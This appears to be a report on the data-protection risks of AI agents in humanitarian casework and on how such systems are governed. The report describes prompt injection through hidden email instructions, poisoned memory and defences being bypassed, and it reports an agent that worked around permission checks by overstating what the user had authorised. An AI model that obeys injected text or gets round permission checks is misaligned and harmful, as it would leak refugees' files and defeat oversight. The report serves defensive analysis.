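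An agent that reads only open data can get a figure wrong or overload a server, but it has no private records to leak. The main privacy risk is that whoever hosts the connector can see the agent's questions, and repeated questions about one district may reveal where an aid agency plans to work.

ActivityInfo, a database platform for humanitarian and development organisations, offers the clearest example of a connector that can reach case files. ActivityInfo (2026) made this connector, an MCP server, public in August after a pilot of a few months. Users can connect ChatGPT, Claude or another assistant to their databases and have it analyse, translate or edit records. The connection is off by default. Once someone turns it on, it covers the whole database, according to ActivityInfo's *Enabling the MCP server for a database*.

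Everything an AI assistant reads goes to the company that runs it. ActivityInfo's *Using AI assistants with sensitive data* advises organisations to treat all of it as disclosed to that company, and to keep health data and cases of gender-based violence out of an assistant's reach unless their data protection adviser decides otherwise. It also suggests putting the most sensitive data in a separate database with the assistant's connection switched off. Following this advice is left to each organisation, and there seem to be no public figures on how many have connected databases containing personal data to an assistant.

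From public information, the large agencies appear to have been more cautious. UNHCR uses its CareLine tool to sort refugees' emails, but has not said publicly whether the tool can open case files. UNHCR (2025) also describes a tool in development that looks for the causes of delays in refugee status procedures and is not meant to decide who is eligible. The International Rescue Committee sets a role and knowledge limits for each of its agents. There is no public sign that UNHCR or WFP lets an agent search its registration database. But three in ten respondents to the January 2026 survey of aid workers used agents, and some may have connected one to files they have access to.

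### When a message becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads, written so that the system treats it as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages. If the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as other places where attackers can hide such text.

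Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this works because the model receives the user's request, the organisation's rules and the email as a single sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which instructions come from whom. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but this can also lead them to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

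Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent without access to private data has nothing to leak. If it reads only trusted text, an attacker can't reach it, and if it can't send information out, the attacker never receives what it found.

An AI agent that answers a complaint inbox linked to a register can open private files, read messages from anyone, and send replies. The agency can't restrict who writes in, because a complaint line that only accepted registered people would shut out those wrongly left off the register. If the agent replies to the sender of a hostile message, it could leak a file without having internet access. The agency therefore has to limit what the agent can open and where it can send anything.

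An aid worker can also easily create the dangerous combination by accident, by connecting one assistant to a case database, a mailbox and the web, each for a good reason. ActivityInfo presents the ability to combine its data with files in other tools as an advantage, and it is useful for comparing a grant proposal with a programme's results. But safety depends on all the connections together, and no single supplier knows about all of them.

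### An assistant with 200,000 files

Suppose an assistant answers complaints and can open all 200,000 files in a country's register. If each hostile message has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Sending 1,000 messages costs almost nothing.

The table shows the average loss from 1,000 hostile messages, assuming that one success is enough to copy everything the assistant can open and that each message succeeds or fails independently of the others.

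| Success rate per message | Chance of at least one success | Average loss if the assistant can open every file | Average loss if it can open only the sender's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99.99% | Almost 200,000 files | 10 files |
| 0.1% | 63% | About 126,000 files | 1 file |
| 0.01% | 10% | About 19,000 files | 0.1 files |

Making the model a hundred times more resistant still leaves an average loss of 19,000 files if the assistant can open every file. Limiting its access to the current case reduces the average loss to 10 files, even with the weakest model, because each successful message can then expose only one file.

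Limiting an AI agent to the open case works only if the database enforces the limit. When a case opens, the system can issue a credential that is valid only for that file and expires when the case closes. Any request for another file then fails, even if a hostile message led the model to make it. Telling the model to read only the open case is not enough, because it may follow the hostile message instead.

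With such a limit, an attacker who writes under their own name gets at most their own file. To get Mariam's, they would have to impersonate her, which is easier after a leak like the one in Gaza. If the assistant replies only to the contact details already on file, the answer still goes to Mariam, but this protects her less if she shares her phone with the person she is afraid of.

An attacker might not get all 200,000 files at once. ActivityInfo warns users that tens of thousands of records fill up a conversation and that the assistant may lose track. But an agent could export the register as one file or work through it in small batches. A limit of 50 files an hour would cap the loss at 1,200 files a day, giving staff time to notice.

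Some tasks, such as looking for duplicates or missing relatives, involve more than one file. For these, an agency can give the agent a tool that returns only yes or no, or that passes possible matches to a staff member, so the agent never needs to open the other files.

### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

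If the attempts had been independent, 24 would have given a 99% chance of success. The actual rate after 200 was much lower, so the model must have resisted some attacks however often the testers tried them. The 99.99% in the example is therefore probably too high for 1,000 similar messages. But a real attacker can learn from failures and change the wording.

The same model performed very differently in the two settings, which suggests that an agent's environment can matter as much as its model. An agent with a few narrow tools for casework would be closer to the restricted setting than one that clicks through the register as staff do. But neither test involved casework, so an agency would have to test its own setup.

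Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. By September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for these attacks. Anthropic's tests included a safeguard that can block a request and hand it to an older model. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own server to keep files away from technology companies would have to add such protection itself.

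Most known attacks on AI agents are demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Criminals are also developing tools to target agents through indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

An agent's credentials can be a weak point even without prompt injection. In August 2025 hackers stole the digital keys of Drift, an AI chat tool that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy data. Google's security researchers said that more than 700 organisations might be affected. An agent can also leak data with no attacker involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration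 file during a routine review, so it read all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. In casework, an agent that can't find Mariam's phone number might look for it in her brother's file.

There seems to be no public case of prompt injection against a humanitarian AI agent. This is not very reassuring, because few such agents can open case files so far and an agency might not notice an attack.

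### Separating instructions from data

One defence is to train the model to give its operator's instructions priority over text it reads while working. Another is to filter incoming text for suspicious instructions. Both reduce the risk, but attackers can work around them. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

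A more reliable approach is to keep hostile text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the details the plan needs. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each detail came from, so it can refuse to send a detail to someone who shouldn't have it. An email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. On a standard set of test tasks, the system completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

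An agency could sort complaints in a similar way. A model without access to the register would read each message, fill in a form with its language and case number, and choose a category and level of urgency from fixed lists. Ordinary software would check the form and open the case. A hostile sender could still get a message marked as urgent and waste a caseworker's time, but could not make the system open other files. If the form included a free-text summary, hostile instructions could pass through it.

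Fixed lists also lose details, such as the knife in Idris's message, so a person should still read the original.

### Which older safeguards carry over

Of the rules aid organisations already have for staff who handle sensitive files, least privilege matters most for agents. It means giving a person or program only the access that its current task needs. Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom call strict adherence to this rule critical in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one of their invented scenarios, which resembles an aid organisation's complaint desk, an agent that sorts support tickets keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at the start, so an attacker who takes over one of its components can reach customers' accounts.

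ActivityInfo avoids this mistake because it checks permissions on every request. An assistant gets the same access as the user who connected it, and the user can reduce that access but not extend it. ActivityInfo's *Understanding permissions for AI assistants* warns against treating a read-only role as safe, since the assistant can still read every record the role covers. If the role covers only one province or hides the health field, those limits also apply to the assistant.

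In many cases, an AI agent should have much less access than the person it works for. Agencies often give caseworkers wide access because nobody knows which family will come to the desk next. The risk is tolerable because a caseworker might open 30 files a day, but an agent with the same login could open thousands.

The security agencies go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out agents that work with case files. An aid agency that uses them anyway should explain in its impact assessment why the benefit justifies the risk.

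Limits also have to hold when the agent tries to get around them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which runs on the same model as Fable 5.1, worked around safety checks or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. It did so to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The rate could be quite different in casework, but these cases are a good reason to enforce limits in the database, where the agent can't change them.

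Logging carries over well to AI agents, with some changes. ActivityInfo records an assistant's edits under the user's name, so the record history alone doesn't show whether the caseworker or the assistant entered a wrong address for Mariam. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity. A system can log both the agent and the person it acts for, and still restrict the agent to that person's permissions. The log should also include every file the agent reads, since someone can steal data without changing it. It can list file numbers instead of contents, so that it doesn't become another copy of the beneficiary data. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

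Separation of duties, which prevents one person from both making and approving a payment, also works for agents. The security agencies suggest separate roles for reading, coordinating and acting, with clear limits on each. They also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Several agents add less protection if they run on the same model, because text that fools one may fool the others.

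Approval by a second person is a good safeguard as long as there aren't too many requests. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 messages a day in six steps each. Spending 15 seconds reviewing each of the 6,000 steps would take 25 hours a day, more than three people could cover in eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would soon approve steps without reading them, as moderators tend to do with drafts.

An agency can require human approval only for steps that nobody can undo. Staff can restore a wrongly changed address from the record history, but they can't take back a file that the agent has sent to a stranger. If 30 messages a day contain personal details or go to a new address, a reviewer could spend two minutes on each and finish in an hour. The reviewer should see the actual recipient and the full text, because the agent's summary could leave out something that a hostile message made it add.

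### Checking the purpose of each query

Purpose limitation is harder to carry over to AI agents, because agencies have mostly relied on staff to understand it. A caseworker is allowed to open Mariam's health record to refer her to a clinic, but not to settle a complaint about her ration. The caseworker's login gives access in both cases, and she knows from her training which is acceptable. An agent with the same login could open the record just as easily in either case.

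The system has to check the purpose of every query. If the open task is a ration complaint, the tools should return only household size, ration card status and recent distributions. The purpose has to come from the task that a staff member opened, because a hostile message could cause the model to give a false purpose. This check works only for purposes defined in advance. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* adds that technical safeguards don't settle who may approve a new use of the data.

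For questions about many people, a tool can return totals instead of records. ActivityInfo recommends this for large forms because the results take up less space, and it also keeps the individual rows from the model. But totals can still reveal personal information. Suppose an agent asks how many households in a camp block include someone with HIV and gets 14, then asks the same about households that don't have exactly seven members and gets 13. If the block has only one household of seven, the two answers together reveal that someone in it has HIV. Hiding totals below five would not prevent this, because both answers are above five.

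An agency can avoid the problem by offering only a fixed set of totals. It can also add noise to answers under differential privacy, but the privacy loss, measured by ε, adds up across answers. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, ten answers about the same data have a total ε of at most 1. If the limit is 1, the system should then stop answering or reuse old answers. The limit has to cover everyone who could compare results, including several agents working for the same person.

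Records that are harmless on their own can also be combined into a profile. A ration file shows that a household consists of a woman and two small children. A transport list shows which day she goes to the clinic, and a complaint mentions that the lock on her shelter is broken. An agent asked which families need a protection visit might combine all of this for every household in the camp. The result would be useful to a protection officer but very dangerous if someone who wanted to harm these families got hold of it. A person could have compiled it before, but it would have taken weeks.

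Ordinary access control doesn't prevent an AI agent from combining records from several sources into a list of people by vulnerability, because it checks one request at a time and each request is allowed. An aid agency can limit how many sources an agent may combine for one task, and require approval for any output that lists people this way. Such a list is new beneficiary data, so it needs its own purpose, access rules and deletion date. Keeping the sources in separate databases helps only if no agent has credentials for all of them.

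### What the agent remembers

Many agents save notes between conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Suppose Mariam tells the help desk that she has moved to another block to get away from a relative, and the agent saves her new location in a note. If she later asks the agency to delete the location, staff may remove it from her file and overlook the note. The agent could also reveal the location when a colleague asks about the relative's case. Staff can find and delete a note, unlike data a model has memorised, but only if they know the note exists.

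If text from a hostile message gets into an agent's memory, it can also affect later cases, even after staff have deleted the message. One of the four attacks in July 2026 used poisoned memory.

The simplest protection is to clear the agent's memory when a case closes and to keep anything worth remembering in the case file, where staff can see, correct and delete it. The agent then won't learn from experience. Udinmwen's article describes agents' lack of institutional memory as a problem because they ignore past warnings. It reports that an assistant exposed passwords after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. But if an agent should never read a file, blocking the file is safer than relying on the agent to remember a warning.

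The conversation history that the supplier keeps is also a form of memory. An agency needs to know how long the supplier stores it and how to have it deleted.

### Why a confidentiality pledge doesn't transfer

Aid workers who handle protection cases usually promise in writing to keep them confidential. The promise works because they understand what a leak could do to someone like Mariam, and because they could lose their jobs for breaking it. An agency can put the same promise into an agent's instructions, but the agent has no job to lose, and a hostile message may override the instructions.

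Software limits and a contract with the supplier have to replace the pledge. ActivityInfo advises against connecting a database that contains personal data to an AI agent through a consumer account. It recommends a contract that bars the supplier from training on the data, names its subcontractors, sets storage periods, requires it to report breaches and allows audits. Even then, suppliers commonly keep conversations for a while to check for abuse, and their staff may read any that the checks flag. An account of rape or torture in a protection file could well trigger such a check, so the supplier's staff might read the files that the agency most wants to protect.

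The caseworker who connected the agent is still bound by her own pledge. But if the system logs the agent's edits under her name, she may have to answer for changes she never saw.

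## Who approves and checks these systems, and how can people object?

If an AI agent enters a wrong address in Mariam's file, the caseworker whose login it used may get the blame, although she probably had no say in whether her agency should use agents. Someone above her may have approved the tool, or it may have had no approval. In March 2026, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve noted in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that no one had yet asked, on behalf of the people affected, who approved humanitarian AI and against what standard.

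AI mostly enters aid organisations without a formal decision to approve it, according to *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now that drew on 70 interviews. Staff use their own accounts, or a supplier adds AI features to software the organisation already has. Purchasing rules don't cover either case because the organisation isn't buying anything. None of the organisations Coppi consulted had a purchasing procedure specifically for AI. They often examined requests from protection teams more closely than those from administrative offices. This is sensible for most software, but it could miss a payment system that flags families for fraud. Some interviewees also described box-ticking, with each partner trusting that another had assessed the risks.

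### An eligibility score under SAFE AI

SAFE AI is an attempt to give the humanitarian sector a common procedure. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, published it in May 2026 with the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory, using UK government funding. Version 1.2 followed in August. The May version, *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), sorts uses of AI into three tiers.

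| Tier | Typical use | Usual time needed | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal advice that is easy to reverse, such as a summary of meeting notes | 1 to 2 days | Short impact assessment and short public record |
| 2, enhanced | Influences priorities or targeting, but people keep oversight | 1 to 2 weeks | Full assessment and record, technical checks, some community involvement |
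| 3, high risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information | Varies | As for tier 2, plus mandatory design work with communities, ongoing monitoring and probably outside specialists |

Suppose an agency in eastern Chad can feed 25,000 of the 60,000 households on its register and wants a model to rank them. This is a tier 3 system, even if staff approve the final list, because the score largely determines which households get food and an organisation in doubt between tiers 2 and 3 has to choose the higher one. The rules also cover simple formulas, so they would still apply if the agency used a proxy means test instead of a neural network.

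The agency then goes through four stages. In the first, it describes the problem without mentioning AI, such as "We have food for 25,000 households and don't know which need it most" rather than "We need a targeting model." It also names a senior person responsible for the system and checks whether it should refuse to use AI. It should stop if, for example, people would have no way to challenge an error, nobody is clearly accountable, or the main reason for the project is pressure from donors.

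One ground for refusal is a disproportionate impact on people who can't opt out, which could apply to almost any eligibility score for food aid. An agency may continue if it can mitigate this impact. Home visits to families just below the cut-off or re-inclusion criteria like Jordan's would help, but merely mentioning human oversight in the project plan would not. If the agency wants to train the model on old registration data, it must also tell people about this new use.

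In the second stage, design, staff and refugees work out what harm errors would cause and agree on red lines, such as never using a family's complaints as a predictor. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agencies pay refugees for this work and consider people whom the system affects but who don't take part, which here would include families missing from the register. Impact assessments at the end of the first two stages determine whether the project may continue.

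In the third stage, the agency signs contracts, builds the model and tests it. Refugees take part in the testing and may notice, for instance, that the form counts two wives of one man as separate households. The agency then writes down what performance it considers acceptable. The people who built the system are not allowed to approve it. However, the framework sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could declare a 40% exclusion error acceptable, follow every step, and still leave out two in five of the families it wanted to reach.

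Before launch, the agency publishes a Transparency Card that lists the system's purpose, data, risks, test results and responsible staff. Families must hear in advance what the score does, how to challenge it and who is accountable. Frontline workers should be able to share the card with refugees in ordinary conversation, so posting it on a website isn't enough.

The fourth stage lasts as long as the system runs. The agency has to reassess a score like this one at least every three months, and immediately if something important changes, such as mass displacement. So under these rules, WFP would have had to reassess its formulas in Lebanon during the 2024 war.

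A useful reassessment includes the families whom the score excluded. Suppose that at launch 20% of the 35,000 excluded households were in need. If staff visit 200 of them at random each quarter, their estimate of that share has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. They would almost certainly notice a rise to 35% but could easily miss a rise to 23%. If 500 of the excluded households speak a minority language, only about three would be in the sample, so the agency would have to visit more of them to learn how the score affects them.

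The agency also needs an incident protocol before launch that sets out who investigates, what counts as an incident, what triggers a pause, how the agency will tell and support the people affected, and how it will document what happened. If a faulty upload deletes the youngest child from 600 households' records and some of those households lose their food, that is an incident even though the model worked as designed, because the agency acted on a wrong output. Pausing the score would be right, but food distribution must continue, so the agency needs a fallback, such as the previous month's list. McElhinney and colleagues add that an organisation with no recorded incidents after a long period should ask whether its reporting works.

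### What SAFE AI leaves open

McElhinney and colleagues state that SAFE AI creates no binding obligations and does not certify anyone. It also isn't a data governance framework, so the agency in Chad still needs everything that data protection rules require, from storage periods to access controls.

The biggest gap is the lack of independent checking. McElhinney and colleagues say SAFE AI differs from self-assessment because outsiders set the standard and can inspect the records. But for now the agency collects and judges its own evidence and approves its own system. An independent audit body is planned for a second phase. It would be free for organisations in the Global South and would cost others less than an individual audit. The August version of CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page still describes independent assurance as the next step.

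There is also little evidence that anyone uses the framework. CDAC Network's page doesn't list any adopters, and there seems to be no public list elsewhere. Experts from WFP, OCHA, the ICRC and the IRC were among the contributors, but that doesn't commit their employers to following it. The framework is only seven months old, so some organisations may be using it without having announced it. Published Transparency Cards would be the best evidence, because they would show whether agencies record awkward findings as well as reassuring ones.

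### Agency policies and the EU AI Act

The UN system's 2022 ethical principles for AI cover large agencies such as UNHCR and WFP. They don't allow AI alone to make decisions that affect fundamental rights. They also give people access to the reasons for and logic behind a decision that AI has influenced, which is more than UNHCR's data protection policy offers. But refugees can't go to court over a breach of the principles.

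The ICRC has had an AI policy since 2024, and its data protection commission can review how the ICRC uses a person's data in an AI system. NetHope, a consortium of more than 60 humanitarian nonprofits, has a voluntary code of conduct for AI. SAFE AI could make all of these comparable. Without a common format, a donor can't easily tell whether two agencies that score the same families test their models equally well.

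The EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only some humanitarian work. It classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to decide who qualifies for essential public benefits. Some of the systems that authorities use to examine asylum claims are also high-risk. People affected by such decisions can ask for an explanation. The Act applies to organisations established in the EU, so a German NGO could fall under it even for work in Chad. But a scoring system that the NGO uses for its own food aid programme may not count as high-risk, since the NGO isn't acting for a public authority. UN agencies could invoke their immunity. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

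The EU AI Act may help indirectly. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to document them, and a humanitarian agency outside the EU can ask for the same documents before it buys a system.

### What to demand from a supplier

Coppi describes how a supplier can change a product after an organisation has approved it. Karim was a prototype chatbot for displaced young people in Lebanon. Its maker renamed it Tessa, and the US National Eating Disorders Association adopted it to help people with eating disorders. Tessa gave only scripted answers until the supplier added generative AI in an upgrade. It then began giving potentially harmful advice, and the association took it offline in 2023. The supplier said the contract allowed the upgrade. The association said nobody had told it about the change and it would not have agreed to it.

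Aid organisations can prevent this kind of dispute with precise contracts. The examples below are invented, but the vague wording resembles common commercial terms.

| Subject | Vague term | Term that protects beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier may use customer content to improve its services | The supplier trains no model on the data, even after removing names |
| New AI features | The supplier may update the product at any time | New AI features stay off until the agency has tested and accepted them |
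| Breaches | The supplier gives notice promptly | The supplier gives notice within 24 hours of suspecting a breach and lists the records affected |
| End of contract | The supplier deletes data on request | The supplier returns the data in a usable format and deletes every copy by a fixed date |

The 24 hours match what WFP already demands of partner NGOs.

McElhinney and colleagues also want contracts to include liability for errors that harm people, penalties for serious breaches, and a right to audit. The agency, or a qualified third party acting for it, could then inspect the system's documentation, logs, performance records and the origin of its training data, during the contract and for some time afterwards. This matters for the eligibility score because an agency can't explain a refusal if the supplier keeps the model's workings secret. But only the agency holds this right, so it doesn't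 let Mariam or a regulator inspect the agency itself.

McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to treat a supplier's refusal of these terms as a red line, but many agencies aren't in a position to do so. Coppi found that even the most influential organisations were uneasy about product upgrades that went beyond what they had agreed to, often because of contracts and confidentiality agreements. A local NGO on a free plan can only accept the standard terms or stop using the product. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that organisations negotiate together, which seems the most realistic way to get better terms. Access Now's *Buyer beware* presents open-source systems that aid organisations develop themselves, or with partners they trust, as the least risky option, but acknowledges that most can't afford them. As an intermediate option, UN agencies can now use the UN's own computing centre to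 host AI and test systems safely.

### WFP, Palantir and suppliers that work for armies

A good contract controls what a supplier does with the data, but not whom else the supplier works for. This was the main issue in the dispute over WFP and Palantir, which also works for intelligence agencies. In February 2019 they announced a five-year, $45 million partnership to analyse WFP's operations and make its deliveries more efficient. Privacy groups and researchers published an open letter asking WFP to reconsider.

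WFP answered that Palantir would not collect data for it, that WFP would keep control of its data, and that Palantir could not use the data for commercial gain. It also said that an earlier project with Palantir, which helped choose and route food, had saved more than 30 million dollars. This is a serious argument, because an agency that has to cut rations needs a strong reason to turn down savings that large.

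The critics had two objections, and WFP's answer dealt mainly with the first. They feared that Palantir could learn about individuals by combining datasets, even datasets without names. Technical and contractual limits can reduce this risk, though outsiders could not check how well these limits worked. The second objection was about neutrality, which means not taking sides in a conflict, and independence from political and military aims. Coppi argues that WFP and Palantir dismissed ethical and human rights criticism by pointing to privacy safeguards. Contractual limits won't reassure a fighter at a checkpoint who believes that WFP shares information with American intelligence, and that belief can endanger staff and stop convoys even if it is false.

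The Houthi authorities made their accusation of spying only months after the announcement. They might well have made it anyway, but the partnership made the accusation easier to believe.

Humanitarian organisations can hardly avoid every AI supplier with military customers. In 2024 the IRC announced a partnership with OpenAI on education for children in crises. Less than two years later, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US Department of War. The head of its robotics team resigned in protest, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI took over work from Anthropic, which had signed a defence contract in 2025 but refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Google and xAI have also signed contracts with the department.

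Cloud storage raises the same problem. Microsoft is one of the main suppliers of cloud and AI services to aid organisations. In 2025, after press reports, it confirmed that an Israeli military intelligence unit had used its cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, and disabled some of the unit's services. According to Coppi, the unit planned to move to Amazon's cloud. An aid agency that left Microsoft over this case might therefore have ended up sharing a cloud provider with the same unit again.

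McElhinney and colleagues recommend that agencies keep checking suppliers after signing a contract, looking for new owners and for links to defence or state surveillance. These checks are useful only if the agency can change suppliers. An agency that keeps its case files in its own database and sends a model only the text it needs can do so fairly quickly. If the supplier also runs the database, leaving could take years, and the supplier will know this. If a supplier also sells to a party to the conflict, the agency should probably use a different one for that country, even at a higher price.

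### What Mariam can do if a score refuses her food

Before Mariam can object to her score, she has to find out that it exists. *SAFE AI Framework* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues) points out that AI can affect refugees who never see or use the system, as their data passes through several agencies. If the help desk tells Mariam only that her family was "not selected", she can't know whether a clerk, a formula or the budget was responsible.

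Mariam's options then depend on what went wrong. Suppose the model predicts that her household spends 22 dollars per person a month, and there is only enough food for households with predictions up to 20 dollars. Her record lists two children instead of three. The formula predicts the logarithm of spending and gives each additional person a weight of −0.15, so adding the missing child multiplies the prediction by e^−0.15, or 0.86. The prediction falls to 18.9 dollars, and the family qualifies. Mariam has a right to have her record corrected, so data protection rules can solve this problem if the agency also recalculates the score.

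Being able to correct a record doesn't help if the record is right and the formula is wrong. If the formula ignores the cost of her father's medicine, for example, a woman has nothing to correct in her file. She needs an appeal in which somebody looks at her family's actual needs and can overrule the score. Razia, a Rohingya woman described in The National, got her place back because her case reached such a person.

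An appeal procedure may not work in practice. In WFP's Lebanon programme, hardly any appeals succeeded. Perhaps the original decisions were mostly right, or perhaps there was no food left for families who deserved to win. An agency can prevent the second problem by reserving places for appeals. Suppose the agency in Chad selects 23,000 households instead of 25,000 and keeps the other 2,000 places for appeals. If four in ten of the 2,000 households dropped from the original list were in need, but eight in ten of the 2,000 that win appeals are, the reserve would reach 800 more households in need with the same amount of food.

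Appeals also need to be decided quickly. If a decision takes three months, a family that wins has already missed three monthly rations. Continuing aid during the appeal avoids this but requires more food. If 10,000 households lose their aid, half of them appeal and each decision takes a month, the agency needs 5,000 extra rations.

There seem to be no comparable public figures on what share of calls to humanitarian complaint lines get an answer, how long an answer takes, or how often the agency changes its decision. WFP reports how many country offices use its standard complaint system, which shows that people can complain but not what happens when they do. Agencies could publish all three figures without revealing anything about individuals. If an agency rarely changes its decisions, it could be because the decisions are good or because the appeal process is poor, so someone outside the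 team should also make a fresh decision on a random sample of rejected appeals.

If the appeal fails, immunity usually prevents Mariam from taking a UN agency to court. UNHCR's review committee deals with data rights, so it could recommend correcting the recorded number of children but not giving the family food. An NGO has no immunity, but suing one from a refugee camp is rarely realistic. As with data complaints, a UN agency could make an independent panel's decisions on appeals binding without giving up its immunity.

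Donors are the most powerful outside check at present. McElhinney and colleagues suggest that they ask for the system's risk tier in the funding proposal, the impact assessment at the design stage, proof of audit rights before purchase, and evidence that people do overrule the system once it is running. Donors could also make funding conditional on shutting down a harmful system. But the pooled funds through which much money reaches local groups carry no conditions on AI, and donors also press agencies to adopt AI and save money.

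Refugees can also object as a group, which matters because one family can't see that a formula excludes many households like theirs. McElhinney and colleagues want communities to have the authority to require that a system be paused or stopped. No agency appears to have publicly given a community this power over a working system. In 2024, researchers for SAFE AI held discussions with 193 participants in Kakuma, where refugees reported that organisations had sometimes asked for their views and then ignored them.

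### Does heavy governance shut out local organisations?

Vota (2026) asks in *Humanitarian Procurement Was Built to Buy Trucks, Not AI Software* whether there are already too many responsible AI guidelines to follow. According to Coppi, even the smallest NGOs may go through dozens of audits a year, and more paperwork hardly seems viable during a funding crisis. If only large agencies can afford the assessments, local groups may lose contracts to them or use AI without telling anyone.

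McElhinney and colleagues reply that the requirements depend on the risk, not the organisation's size, and that organisations can use their existing committees. The framework is also free. This answers the objection well for everyday uses. A local NGO that uses AI to translate reports needs a day or two for tier 1, and writing down which data staff may not enter would prevent some of the worst mistakes.

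A five-person NGO that wants a tier 3 system, such as an eligibility score, faces the same demands as the World Food Programme, including quarterly reassessments and separate people to build and approve the system. Lowering the standard would be unfair to families, because a wrong refusal does them the same harm whoever makes it. But the NGO doesn't have to do all the work itself. If a UN agency requires a partner to use its scoring system, the agency should do the assessment, pay for the partner's share of the monitoring and take responsibility for its errors. If the NGO chose the system itself, another local organisation could review it. If neither arrangement is possible, the NGO can select families using a short list of published criteria that people can check for themselves.
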